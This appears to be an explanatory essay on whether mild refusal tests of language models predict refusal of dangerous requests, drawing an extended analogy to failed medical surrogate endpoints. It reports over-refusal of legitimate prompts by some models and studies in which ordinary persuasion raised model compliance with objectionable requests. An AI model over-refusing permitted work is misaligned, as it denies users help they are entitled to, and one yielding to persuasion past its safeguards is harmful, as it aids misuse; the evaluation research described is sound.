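# When low-stakes refusal tests predict how AI models respond to dangerous requests

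## What do refusal tests measure, and why are mild requests used?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer most requests, but their developers train them to decline some, such as requests for weapon-making instructions or for abuse aimed at a particular person. Researchers call this refusal, and a refusal test measures how often a model declines a fixed set of requests.

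The requests in refusal tests vary greatly in how much damage a full answer could do. A *dangerous request* is one whose full answer could materially help someone cause mass casualties or comparable damage. A *low-stakes refusal test* uses objectionable requests whose answers could do little damage, such as an insult or a racist joke. Researchers can run low-stakes tests fairly freely, and they often use the results to draw conclusions about how models respond to dangerous requests. Whether those conclusions are sound depends on facts about the models that cannot be learned from a low-stakes test alone.

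### How a test produces a refusal rate

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) is an example of a refusal test. It covers hazardous biology, which is far from low-stakes, but tests of milder material work in much the same way. A model should refuse 398 of the test's 542 prompts when an ordinary user sends them, and answer the other 144. The researchers sent every prompt to each of 52 models ten times, because a model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

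A run counted as a refusal if the provider's system returned a code marking a refusal or a filtered response. Otherwise, three other models read the reply and voted on whether it contained the substance the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, while a reply with only generic information counted as a refusal. The *refusal rate* is the share of requests declined, averaged over the runs. On the 398 prompts, it ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

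The other 144 prompts test for *over-refusal*, declining legitimate requests. Without them, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Sonnet 4.6, the best at refusing, answered only 76.3% of these prompts, while most models answered more than 98%.

Measured refusal rates depend on how many times each prompt is sent and how the replies are graded. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public tests to six models in August 2026, then sent the refused ones (leaving out the openly harmful sets) four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the resent prompts drew a mixture of refusals and answers. Jordan warns that these shares depend heavily on how disputed gradings are treated. Some tests identify refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which can overcount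 or undercount them. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, where two judge models found 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often apologises and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judge models gave 11.5%.

A refusal can also come from outside the model. A *safeguard* is anything that stops a system from giving harmful help, and providers use several at once: a filter that screens the user's request, the model's own trained tendency to decline, and a filter that screens the reply. In Jordan's data, the request filter stopped 794 prompts to Opus 5 and the model itself wrote 790 refusals, so about half of the refused prompts never reached the model. Counting the filtered prompts as refusals can change how models rank. On 191 items from the public test HarmBench, Opus 5 itself refused 59.7%, the lowest rate of the six models. The filter stopped another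 34.6%, bringing the total to 94.3%, about the same as GPT-5 mini.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found something similar with protein-design prompts. Of the outright refusals they got from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same policy code, and they concluded that the refusals came more from the route they had used to access the models than from the models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). This matters for any inference from mild to dangerous requests, because a filter built to detect pathogen work is unlikely to react to a request for an insult. A low-stakes test may therefore test the model's training without triggering the filter.

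### What the public tests contain

Two of the best-known public refusal tests cover a broad range of requests. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) lists 510 behaviours that a public model should not exhibit, in seven categories that include harassment, misinformation, cybercrime, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs. A hundred of the items are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) was designed to cover topics more evenly and has 440 instructions, ten for each of 44 topics. The topics range from self-harm and fraud to legal advice, which some developers allow models to give. The paper gives "Write a racist tweet" as an example of a request that most models refuse.

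Both collections include some higher-stakes requests, but an overall refusal rate gives a request for song lyrics the same weight as a request about a chemical weapon, and there are enough milder items to largely determine the average. Many items in older tests also ask for information that is easy to find. One member of the HarmBench team took 20 random items from each of two earlier collections and, in ten minutes of searching on Google, found answers to 55% of one sample and 50% of the other.

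### Why researchers use mild requests

The most obvious reason for using mild requests is that a good test of dangerous ones is itself hazardous. Its prompts show which questions are worth asking, and a model that fails the test answers them. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed their test items before release and trimmed detail that could help a malicious reader. Marshall and colleagues share their biology prompts only on request, and only with organisations that have a record in AI safety research.

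Contracts and laws also give testers reasons to use mild requests. HarmBench based its prompts on the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies, so they are, more or less by design, requests for things the providers forbid. An outside researcher who sends such prompts without an agreement risks losing access, and the risk presumably grows with the severity of the request. For a few subjects, the answer itself is a legal problem. United States law, for example, restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it. It is hard to say how much these risks deter testers in practice.

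Mild requests are easier to test because they require less expertise. Anyone can judge whether a tweet is racist, but fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the BioTIER prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. Judging whether a model's answer actually works also requires such specialists, and BioTIER does not yet include that step.

Researchers also use mild requests because they can publish them in an appendix. Others need to see the prompts to repeat a test or find mistakes in it. Most dangerous prompts can't be published, so readers have to take those results on trust.

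Experimenters also use mild requests because they make changes in the refusal rate easier to detect. If a model refuses a request every time, its refusal rate cannot rise, and a modest weakening of its safeguards may not measurably lower it. An experiment on what changes refusal therefore needs requests that the model sometimes answers, and those tend to be the milder ones.

### From a mild result to a serious conclusion

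These are good reasons to run low-stakes tests, but they give no reason to think the results also hold for dangerous requests. Published work often goes from justifying the tests to generalizing their results in a single sentence.

In *Call Me A Jerk*, a clear example from psychological research on persuasion, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) used classic techniques of human persuasion when asking GPT-4o mini, a small model, to insult the user or explain how to make lidocaine, a common local anaesthetic. The techniques roughly doubled compliance. They concluded that the findings reveal "risks of manipulation by bad actors", which may be true, although a bad actor would gain very little from getting a model to insult them.

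The larger follow-up by Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, was a stronger experiment. It covered 126,000 conversations with three newer models and six regulated substances, which the researchers sampled from official lists instead of picking by hand. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. They conclude that a malicious user can use ordinary persuasion to raise "the chance of compliance with a dangerous request". Illicit drug-making can hurt people, but on a far smaller scale than a mass-casualty attack. The researchers also kept only substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, which was sensible for measuring an effect but excluded any request the models refused every time. The experiment is therefore good evidence about persuasion when models sometimes refuse, but it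 leaves open whether persuasion works on requests they consistently refuse.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* stretched the conclusion further by discussing the drug result alongside the US government's order that Anthropic withdraw its Fable and Mythos models. Officials feared users could coax those models into revealing security flaws in software, but the study had tested neither the models nor any request about software. Xie and colleagues extrapolate in a similar but milder way when they write that the ability to refuse a request like the racist tweet helps reduce the likelihood of misuse.

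In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They argue that researchers routinely conflate measures such as refusal rates with real-world outcomes. They describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which designers turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts and then turn the replies into a number, losing information at each step. In 79% of the benchmarks the main or only result was a pass/fail rate, and 68% relied on single exchanges with no follow-up. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. This count matters most for comparing mild and dangerous requests, because a test that does not record severity cannot show whether refusal changes with it.

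Yu and colleagues also show that a refusal rate can be a poor guide to outcomes even when nothing is wrong with the test. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of self-harm requests (97.8%) and hateful ones (95.1%), but when they weighted those figures by how often real users send each kind of request, the expected rate of harmful answers was about seven times higher for hateful content. They conclude that current benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a deployed system is safe. The review relies on hand coding, and its authors ask readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. It also documents how researchers build and report scores but doesn't measure how far any score departs from the harm it stands for, so it shows that evidence of a link between the two is usually missing, not that there is no link.

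### Four uses of a score

How much that gap matters depends on what someone wants the score for.

A company choosing between two models only needs a test to rank them correctly. A low-stakes test does this only if the models that refuse mild requests more often also refuse dangerous requests more often. The percentages can differ widely. Even within one subject, ranking models by overall refusal rate can give a poor order. Among the 19 models that Weidener and colleagues tested, Grok 4.20 was the best at telling risky prompts from benign ones but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

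Researchers can use a refusal test to judge whether an intervention, such as a new training method, filter or model version, has helped. Mazeika and colleagues did this with their own test after training a small model to resist automatically generated attacks. The strongest such attack succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for the next most robust model. The gain was smaller for attacks unlike those used in training. Treating a result like this as protection against dangerous requests requires evidence that interventions that change how often models refuse mild requests also change how often they refuse dangerous ones. Showing that the two kinds of test rank models similarly is not enough, because careful developers' models may do well on both even if a particular training method improves only one.

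Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, using the same prompts and grading. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8's barely changed. Almost all of Gemini's refusals in the second test came from the provider's interface, while none had in the first. A low-stakes test might well have missed this change if the interface's new filter was specific to biology. Tracking a model over time with mild requests therefore requires the relation between mild and dangerous refusals to stay the same while the provider changes the safeguards, and nobody outside the company may know when those changes happen.

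Certifying an absolute level of protection is the most demanding use of a refusal test, because the score has to be accurate on the subjects that matter. The four best models on BioTIER refused between 94% and 97% of the hazardous prompts. But a single theme accounted for 42–45% of their failures, and they answered up to 83% of the prompts within it. A model could therefore refuse about 95% of prompts overall and still give little protection on one of the subjects the test was built to cover. Since this can happen on a test made of high-risk prompts, a high score on mild prompts is by itself weak evidence of how much protection a model gives against dangerous ones.

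### From refusal to harm

Nobody ultimately cares about refusals for their own sake. A low-stakes score is reassuring only if a chain of outcomes holds:

1. The system refuses mild requests.
2. It refuses dangerous requests.
3. It withholds usable help. Refusal and usefulness can come apart: HarmBench counts an attempt to write malicious code as a failure even if the code does not work, and in RefusalBench about half the models hedged on the riskiest prompts while still giving part of the help.
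4. It gives no *uplift*, meaning that access to the system does not raise a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Marshall and colleagues describe their own score as an upper limit on access to information, and they call studies of real uplift "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained".
5. Nobody comes to harm who would otherwise have been safe.

Medical researchers distinguish between a *true endpoint*, the outcome that a decision is about, and a *surrogate endpoint*, an outcome they measure in its place because it is quicker, cheaper or safer to observe. For example, they may measure blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes. In the chain above, harm is the true endpoint and every earlier step is a surrogate for it. Much of the practical argument is about the first link, where refusing mild requests stands in for refusing dangerous ones. Even if the two matched perfectly, refusing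 dangerous requests would still be only a surrogate for harm, though a better one.

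## Why did trusted stand-in measures fail in medicine?

Doctors have often trusted a surrogate endpoint for good reasons and still been wrong. Researchers discovered the best-known failures by running large trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or fractures as well as the surrogate. A few surrogates have passed the same check.

### Heart drugs that suppressed the warning sign

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra, early heartbeats, called premature ventricular beats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s, doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, and it was natural to expect that the drugs would also prevent sudden deaths.

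The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that expectation with three drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine. It recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Each patient first tried the drugs while wearing a portable heart monitor. Patients went on to the main comparison only if a drug had suppressed their premature beats, and were then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. By March 1989, 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75%) had reached that stage, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). This design favored the surrogate, since everyone in the comparison had already responded to treatment.

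After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The final report of the *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) breaks these deaths down by cause. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Other heart problems, mostly shock after a new heart attack, killed 17 on the drugs and 5 on placebo. Deaths unrelated to the heart were rare in both groups (3 and 5).

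Without a placebo group, doctors would have struggled to notice any of this. Fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so doctors could not have spotted the problem from the patients who survived. When a heart attack survivor on one of these drugs died suddenly, the obvious explanation was the heart disease.

### Where the reasoning can break

In 1996 the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets published an influential classification of such failures in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. A surrogate is most trustworthy when the disease leads to the surrogate, the surrogate leads to the true endpoint, and the treatment acts only along that route. DeMets, in *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces their diagram of what can go wrong:

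- The surrogate is not on the causal path. The disease produces both the surrogate and the bad outcome, so changing the surrogate does nothing for the patient.
- The disease has other paths to the outcome, and the treatment blocks only the one that runs through the surrogate.
- The treatment works along a path that the surrogate misses or barely registers. Here the surrogate can hide a real benefit.
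- The treatment has effects of its own, separate from the disease process, that help or harm the patient.

Premature beats may be largely a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death. That would explain why suppressing them failed to save lives, but not why more patients died. A drug that only removed a harmless sign would have left the two groups' death rates equal. Encainide and flecainide must have done some damage of their own, so CAST belongs mainly with the treatments that act outside the surrogate. The obvious suspicion is that the drugs sometimes set off fatal rhythms, though the final report describes the mechanism as unknown.

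Statisticians call this kind of result the *surrogate paradox*. A treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes, yet it makes the true endpoint worse.

### Raising "good" cholesterol

People with low levels of HDL ("good") cholesterol have more heart disease. NEJM Journal Watch noted that this is true even of patients whose LDL ("bad") cholesterol is already low because they take a statin. Raising HDL looked like the obvious next step. Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised it by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between HDL and other particles in the blood. A specialist told MDedge that drugs that block CETP had held the most promise of all the HDL-raising drugs because they could raise HDL by 50–100%.

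Pfizer's ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All of them took a statin, and a random half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72.1% and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 24.9%, both changes in the desired direction. But the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than with the statin alone, and the death rate was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). Pfizer halted the trial when an interim count showed 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the statin-only group.

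Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) gives two possible explanations. Torcetrapib might have had a harmful side effect unrelated to CETP, or the extra HDL it produced might not have worked normally.

There is decent evidence that torcetrapib's harm came from a side effect. The drug raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, which earlier, smaller trials had shown signs of, and it disturbed the hormone aldosterone and the balance of salts in the blood. Patients on the drug whose potassium fell or whose bicarbonate rose by more than the median amount had a higher risk of death. The investigators looked for that pattern only after seeing the results, and they could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

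Higher HDL also does not appear to prevent heart disease. Some people naturally have low CETP activity and less heart disease, and NewAmsterdam Pharma's *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025) cites genetic studies that attribute their protection to lower LDL, not higher HDL. NewAmsterdam is developing a newer CETP blocker, obicetrapib, to lower LDL, so it has a commercial interest in this interpretation. If this interpretation is right, raising HDL with torcetrapib gave patients no benefit to offset the drug's harmful side effects.

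LDL cholesterol, among the best-supported surrogates in medicine, was also misleading here. It fell by a quarter in the group where more people died. Even a sound surrogate can miss harm that a drug causes in ways the surrogate doesn't measure.

### Lowering blood sugar

Doctors track diabetes by measuring glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. In observational studies, each extra percentage point was associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12–14% more deaths. Some guidelines recommended near-normal levels for selected patients before anyone had run a trial large enough to check whether reaching them prevented heart disease.

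*Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes Study Group, 2008) reports the results of the ACCORD trial, which was designed to settle the question. The trial enrolled 10,251 patients with type 2 diabetes who had cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it. Their median glycated haemoglobin was 8.1%. The trial randomly assigned them to intensive treatment, which aimed for less than 6.0%, or standard treatment, which aimed for 7.0–7.9%. Doctors treating the intensive group could use any combination of drugs and saw their patients monthly at first.

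Within a year, median HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. If the link seen in observational studies had held, a gap of that size would have meant roughly 12% fewer deaths. Instead, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, a 22% higher death rate. That is one extra death for every 95 people treated for three and a half years. The investigators stopped intensive treatment 17 months early.

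Intensive treatment had mixed effects. Non-fatal heart attacks were less common with it (3.6% of patients, against 4.6% in the comparison group), but deaths from cardiovascular causes were more common (2.6%, against 1.8%). The main outcome, which combined both with non-fatal strokes, occurred in 352 patients given intensive treatment and 371 in the comparison group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

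A second large trial, ADVANCE, helps narrow down the cause. Its intensively treated patients also reached 6.4%, but *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, a review comparing the major trials, shows no excess deaths among them. They started from a lower level (7.2%), and far fewer had episodes of severely low blood sugar (2.7%, compared with 16.2% in ACCORD). Since the two groups reached the same value of the surrogate but fared differently, how they reached it or who the patients were must matter. The most plausible classification for ACCORD is therefore a treatment with harmful effects of its own.

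Low blood sugar is often suspected as the cause, and *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* reports that researchers considered the harm related to it. The ACCORD group found little evidence for this. Its reviewers judged only one death in each trial group to be probably related to low blood sugar, and it found no explanation in exploratory analyses of low blood sugar, weight gain and particular drugs.

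The harm is also less certain in ACCORD than in CAST. The confidence interval for the increase in deaths ran from 1% to 46%, and the ACCORD group calculated that its 15 secondary and subgroup tests had a 54% chance of producing at least one significant result by chance. A later reanalysis, *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* (2023), adjusted for patients who switched treatment and concluded that the therapy reduced deaths. The safer reading of ACCORD is that a large improvement in the surrogate did not reduce deaths as predicted and may have increased them.

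A surrogate can also make a helpful treatment look harmful, as happened in an earlier diabetes trial. The trial followed 1,441 patients for an average of six years to see whether tight glucose control protected their eyesight. According to DeMets, the early trend in microaneurysms, tiny blood-filled bulges in the vessels of the retina, was unfavourable. Longer follow-up showed a definite reduction in visual impairment and laser surgery. Stopping the trial because of the early trend would have meant rejecting a treatment that protected patients' sight.

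### Denser bones that broke more often

Bone loss after menopause raises the risk of fractures, and sodium fluoride stimulates the body to form bone. In a four-year trial, researchers gave fluoride or a placebo to 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who had already had spinal fractures. Every woman also took calcium.

Fluoride raised bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. But the women who took it had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference within the range of chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, against 24. Only about two-thirds of the women completed the trial, so it is not strong evidence by itself. *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000) reviewed the wider set of trials and reached much the same conclusion. Bone density in the spine rose, but spinal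 fractures did not fall, and higher doses led to more fractures elsewhere.

A density scan measures how much mineral a bone contains, but a bone's strength also depends on its structure and the quality of new bone. Fluoride may have produced weaker bone. It also reduced density by 4% in the shaft of the forearm, which is mostly hard outer bone. In Fleming and DeMets's terms, fractures have causes other than low spinal density, and fluoride seems to have made some of them worse.

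### A failure with genetics behind it

A trial that reported in November 2026 makes it harder to blame these failures on naive reasoning from correlations. Lipoprotein(a), or Lp(a), is a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood. Human genetics had long supported it as a cause of cardiovascular disease (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). People inherit gene variants more or less at random, so such evidence is usually better than a simple comparison of patients with high and low levels.

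The Lp(a)HORIZON trial gave the drug pelacarsen or a placebo to 8,323 people with cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a). Pelacarsen lowered Lp(a) by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), but it did not significantly reduce the combined rate of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent coronary procedures. *A promising new medicine against heart disease fails unexpectedly* (Stein, 2026) reports that doctors had expected the drug to save lives.

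It is too early to assign a cause with confidence. Lp(a) might not help cause the disease after all, or it might, but these patients' disease might by then have been advancing in other ways. Genetic studies compare people whose levels have been high or low all their lives, which differs from lowering the level for a few years in someone who is already ill.

### Surrogates that held up

Disease-free survival in colon cancer is probably the clearest success. After surgeons remove a tumour, many patients have further treatment to stop the cancer returning. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. Researchers use it as a stand-in for overall survival, the time until death from any cause.

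*A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026) graded the evidence on 12 surrogates in colorectal cancer, using 39 evaluations from 18 published analyses. Disease-free survival was the only surrogate with consistently high-quality evidence. Its median R² with overall survival was 0.92. R² here measures *trial-level association*, which is how well treatments' effects on the surrogate predict their effects on overall survival, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

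For colon cancer, researchers had a collection of randomised trials showing that treatments which improved the surrogate also improved survival, and by about as much as one would predict. They had no such collection for HDL or premature beats. Doctors knew only that patients with a worse surrogate tended to do worse, which is an *individual-level association*.

The surrogate plausibly works because recurrence is a major route from early colon cancer to death, so a treatment that prevents recurrence removes much of the risk of death. However, the two measures agree partly because both count deaths as events.

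Prostate cancer has both a good and a bad stand-in measure for overall survival. Gharzai, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Intermediate clinical endpoints for surrogacy in localised prostate cancer*, pooled 75 randomised trials with 53,631 patients. Metastasis-free survival, the time until the cancer spreads to distant parts of the body or the patient dies, predicted treatments' effects on overall survival well. "Biochemical failure", a rise in the blood marker PSA after treatment, did not predict them well. A rising PSA comes earlier and is easier to measure, but many men who have one eventually die of something else.

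| Cancer | Surrogate for overall survival | R² across trials |
|---|---|---|
| Colon, stage II–III | Disease-free survival | 0.92 (median) |
| Prostate, localised | Metastasis-free survival | 0.78 |
| Colorectal, metastatic | Progression-free survival (time until the tumour grows or the patient dies) | 0.55 (median) |
| Prostate, localised | Progression-free survival | 0.46 |
| Prostate, localised | Biochemical failure | 0.38 |
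| Colorectal, metastatic | Response rate (share of patients whose tumours shrink) | 0.33 (median) |
| Prostate, localised | Return of the cancer at its original site | 0.09 |

These figures come from two reviews that used different methods, and some are imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for metastasis-free survival runs from 0.59 to 0.89. Even so, some of the weakest surrogates are among the quickest to observe. The surrogates that predict survival best tend to be those closest to it, which save the least time.

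A stand-in measure that works for one cancer or type of treatment may not work for another. Ciani, Cantrell and Davis (2014), in *Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Advanced Solid Tumors*, reviewed 31 analyses covering 1,363 trials and found that the link between tumour progression and survival was generally weak. In ovarian cancer it was strong, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.95. In stomach cancer and in glioblastoma, a brain cancer, researchers had checked only whether patients whose tumours grew sooner also died sooner. They had not compared treatments' effects on tumour growth with their effects on survival. The 2026 colorectal review calls for a reassessment now that doctors use immunotherapy, which works differently from the older chemotherapy.

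### The case for using them anyway

Researchers still rely on surrogates despite this record. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming explain in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that trials measuring how patients feel, function or survive take many people and a lot of time and money, which gives researchers strong incentives to look for something smaller. Survival also depends on many things besides the treatment, which dilutes the effect a trial is meant to detect.

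Recent trials of cholesterol drugs show how much faster and smaller a trial can be when it uses a stand-in measure. *Enlicitide LDL-C Lowering Holds Across Risk Levels Up to 2 Years* (Steinzor, 2026) describes the two trials behind the approval of enlicitide, a pill that lowers LDL. One measured its main result at 24 weeks, and the other needed only 303 patients. Lp(a)HORIZON, which counted heart attacks and deaths, took seven years and recruited in 42 countries. If a drug works, most patients go without it while a trial like that runs.

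Surrogates are easiest to defend in early research. DeMets, who is sceptical of them overall, accepts them for choosing doses and for checking whether a drug does anything. An early mistake wastes money, but researchers can catch it in a later trial before many patients take the drug. He argues for relying on surrogates as little as possible in the large final trials, because a surrogate that works for one drug may fail for the next, even within the same class.

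### What regulators accept

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this trade-off by sorting surrogates according to the evidence behind them. It will grant ordinary approval based on a surrogate it considers established, such as LDL cholesterol. The FDA approved enlicitide in July 2026 because the drug had cut LDL by more than half.

This kind of approval does not allow the company to claim that its drug prevents heart attacks. For example, NewAmsterdam could discuss an application for obicetrapib based on its LDL results, but Fierce Biotech's *NewAmsterdam's stock rises on early sign cholesterol drug improves cardiovascular outcomes* reports that any claim about cardiovascular events would have to wait for a trial of almost 10,000 people. That seems sensible given what happened with torcetrapib, which blocked the same protein and also lowered LDL.

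For serious diseases with few good treatments, the FDA also offers *accelerated approval*, which requires only that the surrogate be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company normally has to run a further trial to confirm that patients do benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they don't. Since 2022, US law has also let the agency require that this trial be under way before it grants the approval. In the meantime, patients take a drug whose benefit nobody has confirmed. Many drugs approved this way never reach full approval (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*).

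The bodies that decide whether a health system should pay for a drug make their own judgements about surrogate measures. Ciani and colleagues note that Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has based some recommendations entirely on surrogate results. Germany's equivalent, IQWiG, grades a benefit inferred from a surrogate as proven, indicated, hinted at or unproven, depending on how reliable the studies are and how closely treatment effects on the surrogate correlate with those on the final outcome. When Ciani and colleagues applied this scheme to advanced solid tumours, progression-free survival was an acceptable surrogate in only two cancers, metastatic colorectal and ovarian, and only for patients on conventional chemotherapy.

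## What must be shown before a stand-in may replace the real outcome?

Regulators need a way to grade surrogates as established, promising or unproven. Statisticians have worked on this since the late 1980s, first with criteria that could be checked in a single trial and later by comparing many trials. The question affects a lot of research. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20–78% of trials have a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

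### Prentice's definition and the four criteria

Let T be the true endpoint, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, with Z = 1 for patients who get the new drug and Z = 0 for the comparison group. The distribution of T (how often each value occurs) is f(T), and its distribution among patients on a given treatment is f(T | Z).

The starting point for most later work is a definition from Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. S is a surrogate for T if a test of whether treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. In symbols:

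f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T)

Under Prentice's criterion, the treatment must leave the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the true endpoint unchanged. The criterion does not restrict the size of the two effects, or even their direction. Prentice considered requiring a quantitative link but thought a qualitative one would be much easier to apply.

Prentice's definition of a surrogate always refers to particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice did not think it practical to look for a surrogate that works for every treatment.

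Checking the definition directly would take a large number of trials that measured both endpoints. Researchers therefore use four criteria that they can examine within one trial:

1. Treatment changes the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
2. Treatment changes the true endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, treatment makes no further difference to the true endpoint: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

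People usually call all four the Prentice criteria, but *Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* (Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2004) points out that only the last two are Prentice's own.

The fourth criterion is the most important. A drug's effect on deaths depends on how many patients end up at each value of the surrogate and on the death rate at each value. If the fourth criterion holds, the drug cannot alter those death rates, so it can affect deaths only by changing patients' surrogate values. A drug that leaves every patient's surrogate value unchanged therefore has no effect on deaths.

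Conversely, a drug that changes the surrogate must also change the true endpoint. The third criterion guarantees this only when the surrogate has two values. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives a counterexample with three values. The share of patients who reach the true endpoint is 20% at the first value, 50% at the second and 80% at the third, regardless of treatment. The treatment changes the surrogate by moving patients from the middle group to both extremes, but the two shifts cancel out, so 56% of patients reach the true endpoint in both arms.

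The second criterion is also awkward, because it requires a trial that has already found an effect on the true endpoint, and anyone with such a trial hardly needs a surrogate for that treatment.

### Why the fourth criterion is hard to establish

The fourth criterion requires a difference to be zero, which a trial cannot prove. A trial may find no difference only because it was too small.

A trial that Buyse and Molenberghs analysed shows the difficulty. It compared interferon-α with a placebo in patients who were gradually losing their sight. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on a vision chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. The trial comfortably met the first three criteria, though the drug made sight worse.

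The fourth criterion requires comparing patients with the same six-month result. Among those who had lost two lines by then, 30 of 38 on placebo (79%) and 38 of 47 on interferon (81%) later reached the true endpoint. Among those who had not, the figures were 9 of 65 (14%) and 9 of 40 (23%). The gap in the second group could easily be due to chance, but it could also be a real effect of the drug that the surrogate missed, and 190 patients are too few to tell which. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* (2020) also gives lack of statistical power as a main reason this criterion is hard to verify in a single trial.

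The criterion is also hard to meet because it rules out every route from treatment to outcome that bypasses the surrogate. Prentice considered breast cancer screening, with a diagnosis of advanced cancer as a surrogate for death from the disease. Women without an advanced diagnosis must have the same risk of death whether or not they were screened, and so must women with one. The first condition requires a definition of "advanced" broad enough to include nearly all dangerous cancers. The second requires a definition narrow enough that earlier detection no longer helps the women diagnosed, so broadening the definition to meet the first condition makes the second harder to meet.

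Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. He later wrote, in a passage that Alonso and colleagues quote, that the framework was meant to show how special the circumstances must be before an early surrogate gives direct information about a later outcome. A current guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

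### A worked example of the surrogate paradox

The fourth criterion still explains very well how a surrogate can mislead. Consider an invented drug for irregular heartbeat, loosely modelled on those in the CAST trial. The surrogate is a corrected rhythm and the true endpoint is death. The drug raises the share of patients with a corrected rhythm from 20% to 60%. With 1,000 patients in each arm, the results are:

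| Group | Patients | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated, rhythm corrected | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Untreated, not corrected | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Treated, rhythm corrected | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Treated, not corrected | 400 | 16% | 64 |

Deaths rise from 90 (9%) to 124 (12.4%) with the drug, even though it triples the share of patients with a corrected rhythm. In both arms, patients with a corrected rhythm are less likely to die, so a doctor looking at either arm alone would correctly conclude that a corrected rhythm is a good sign.

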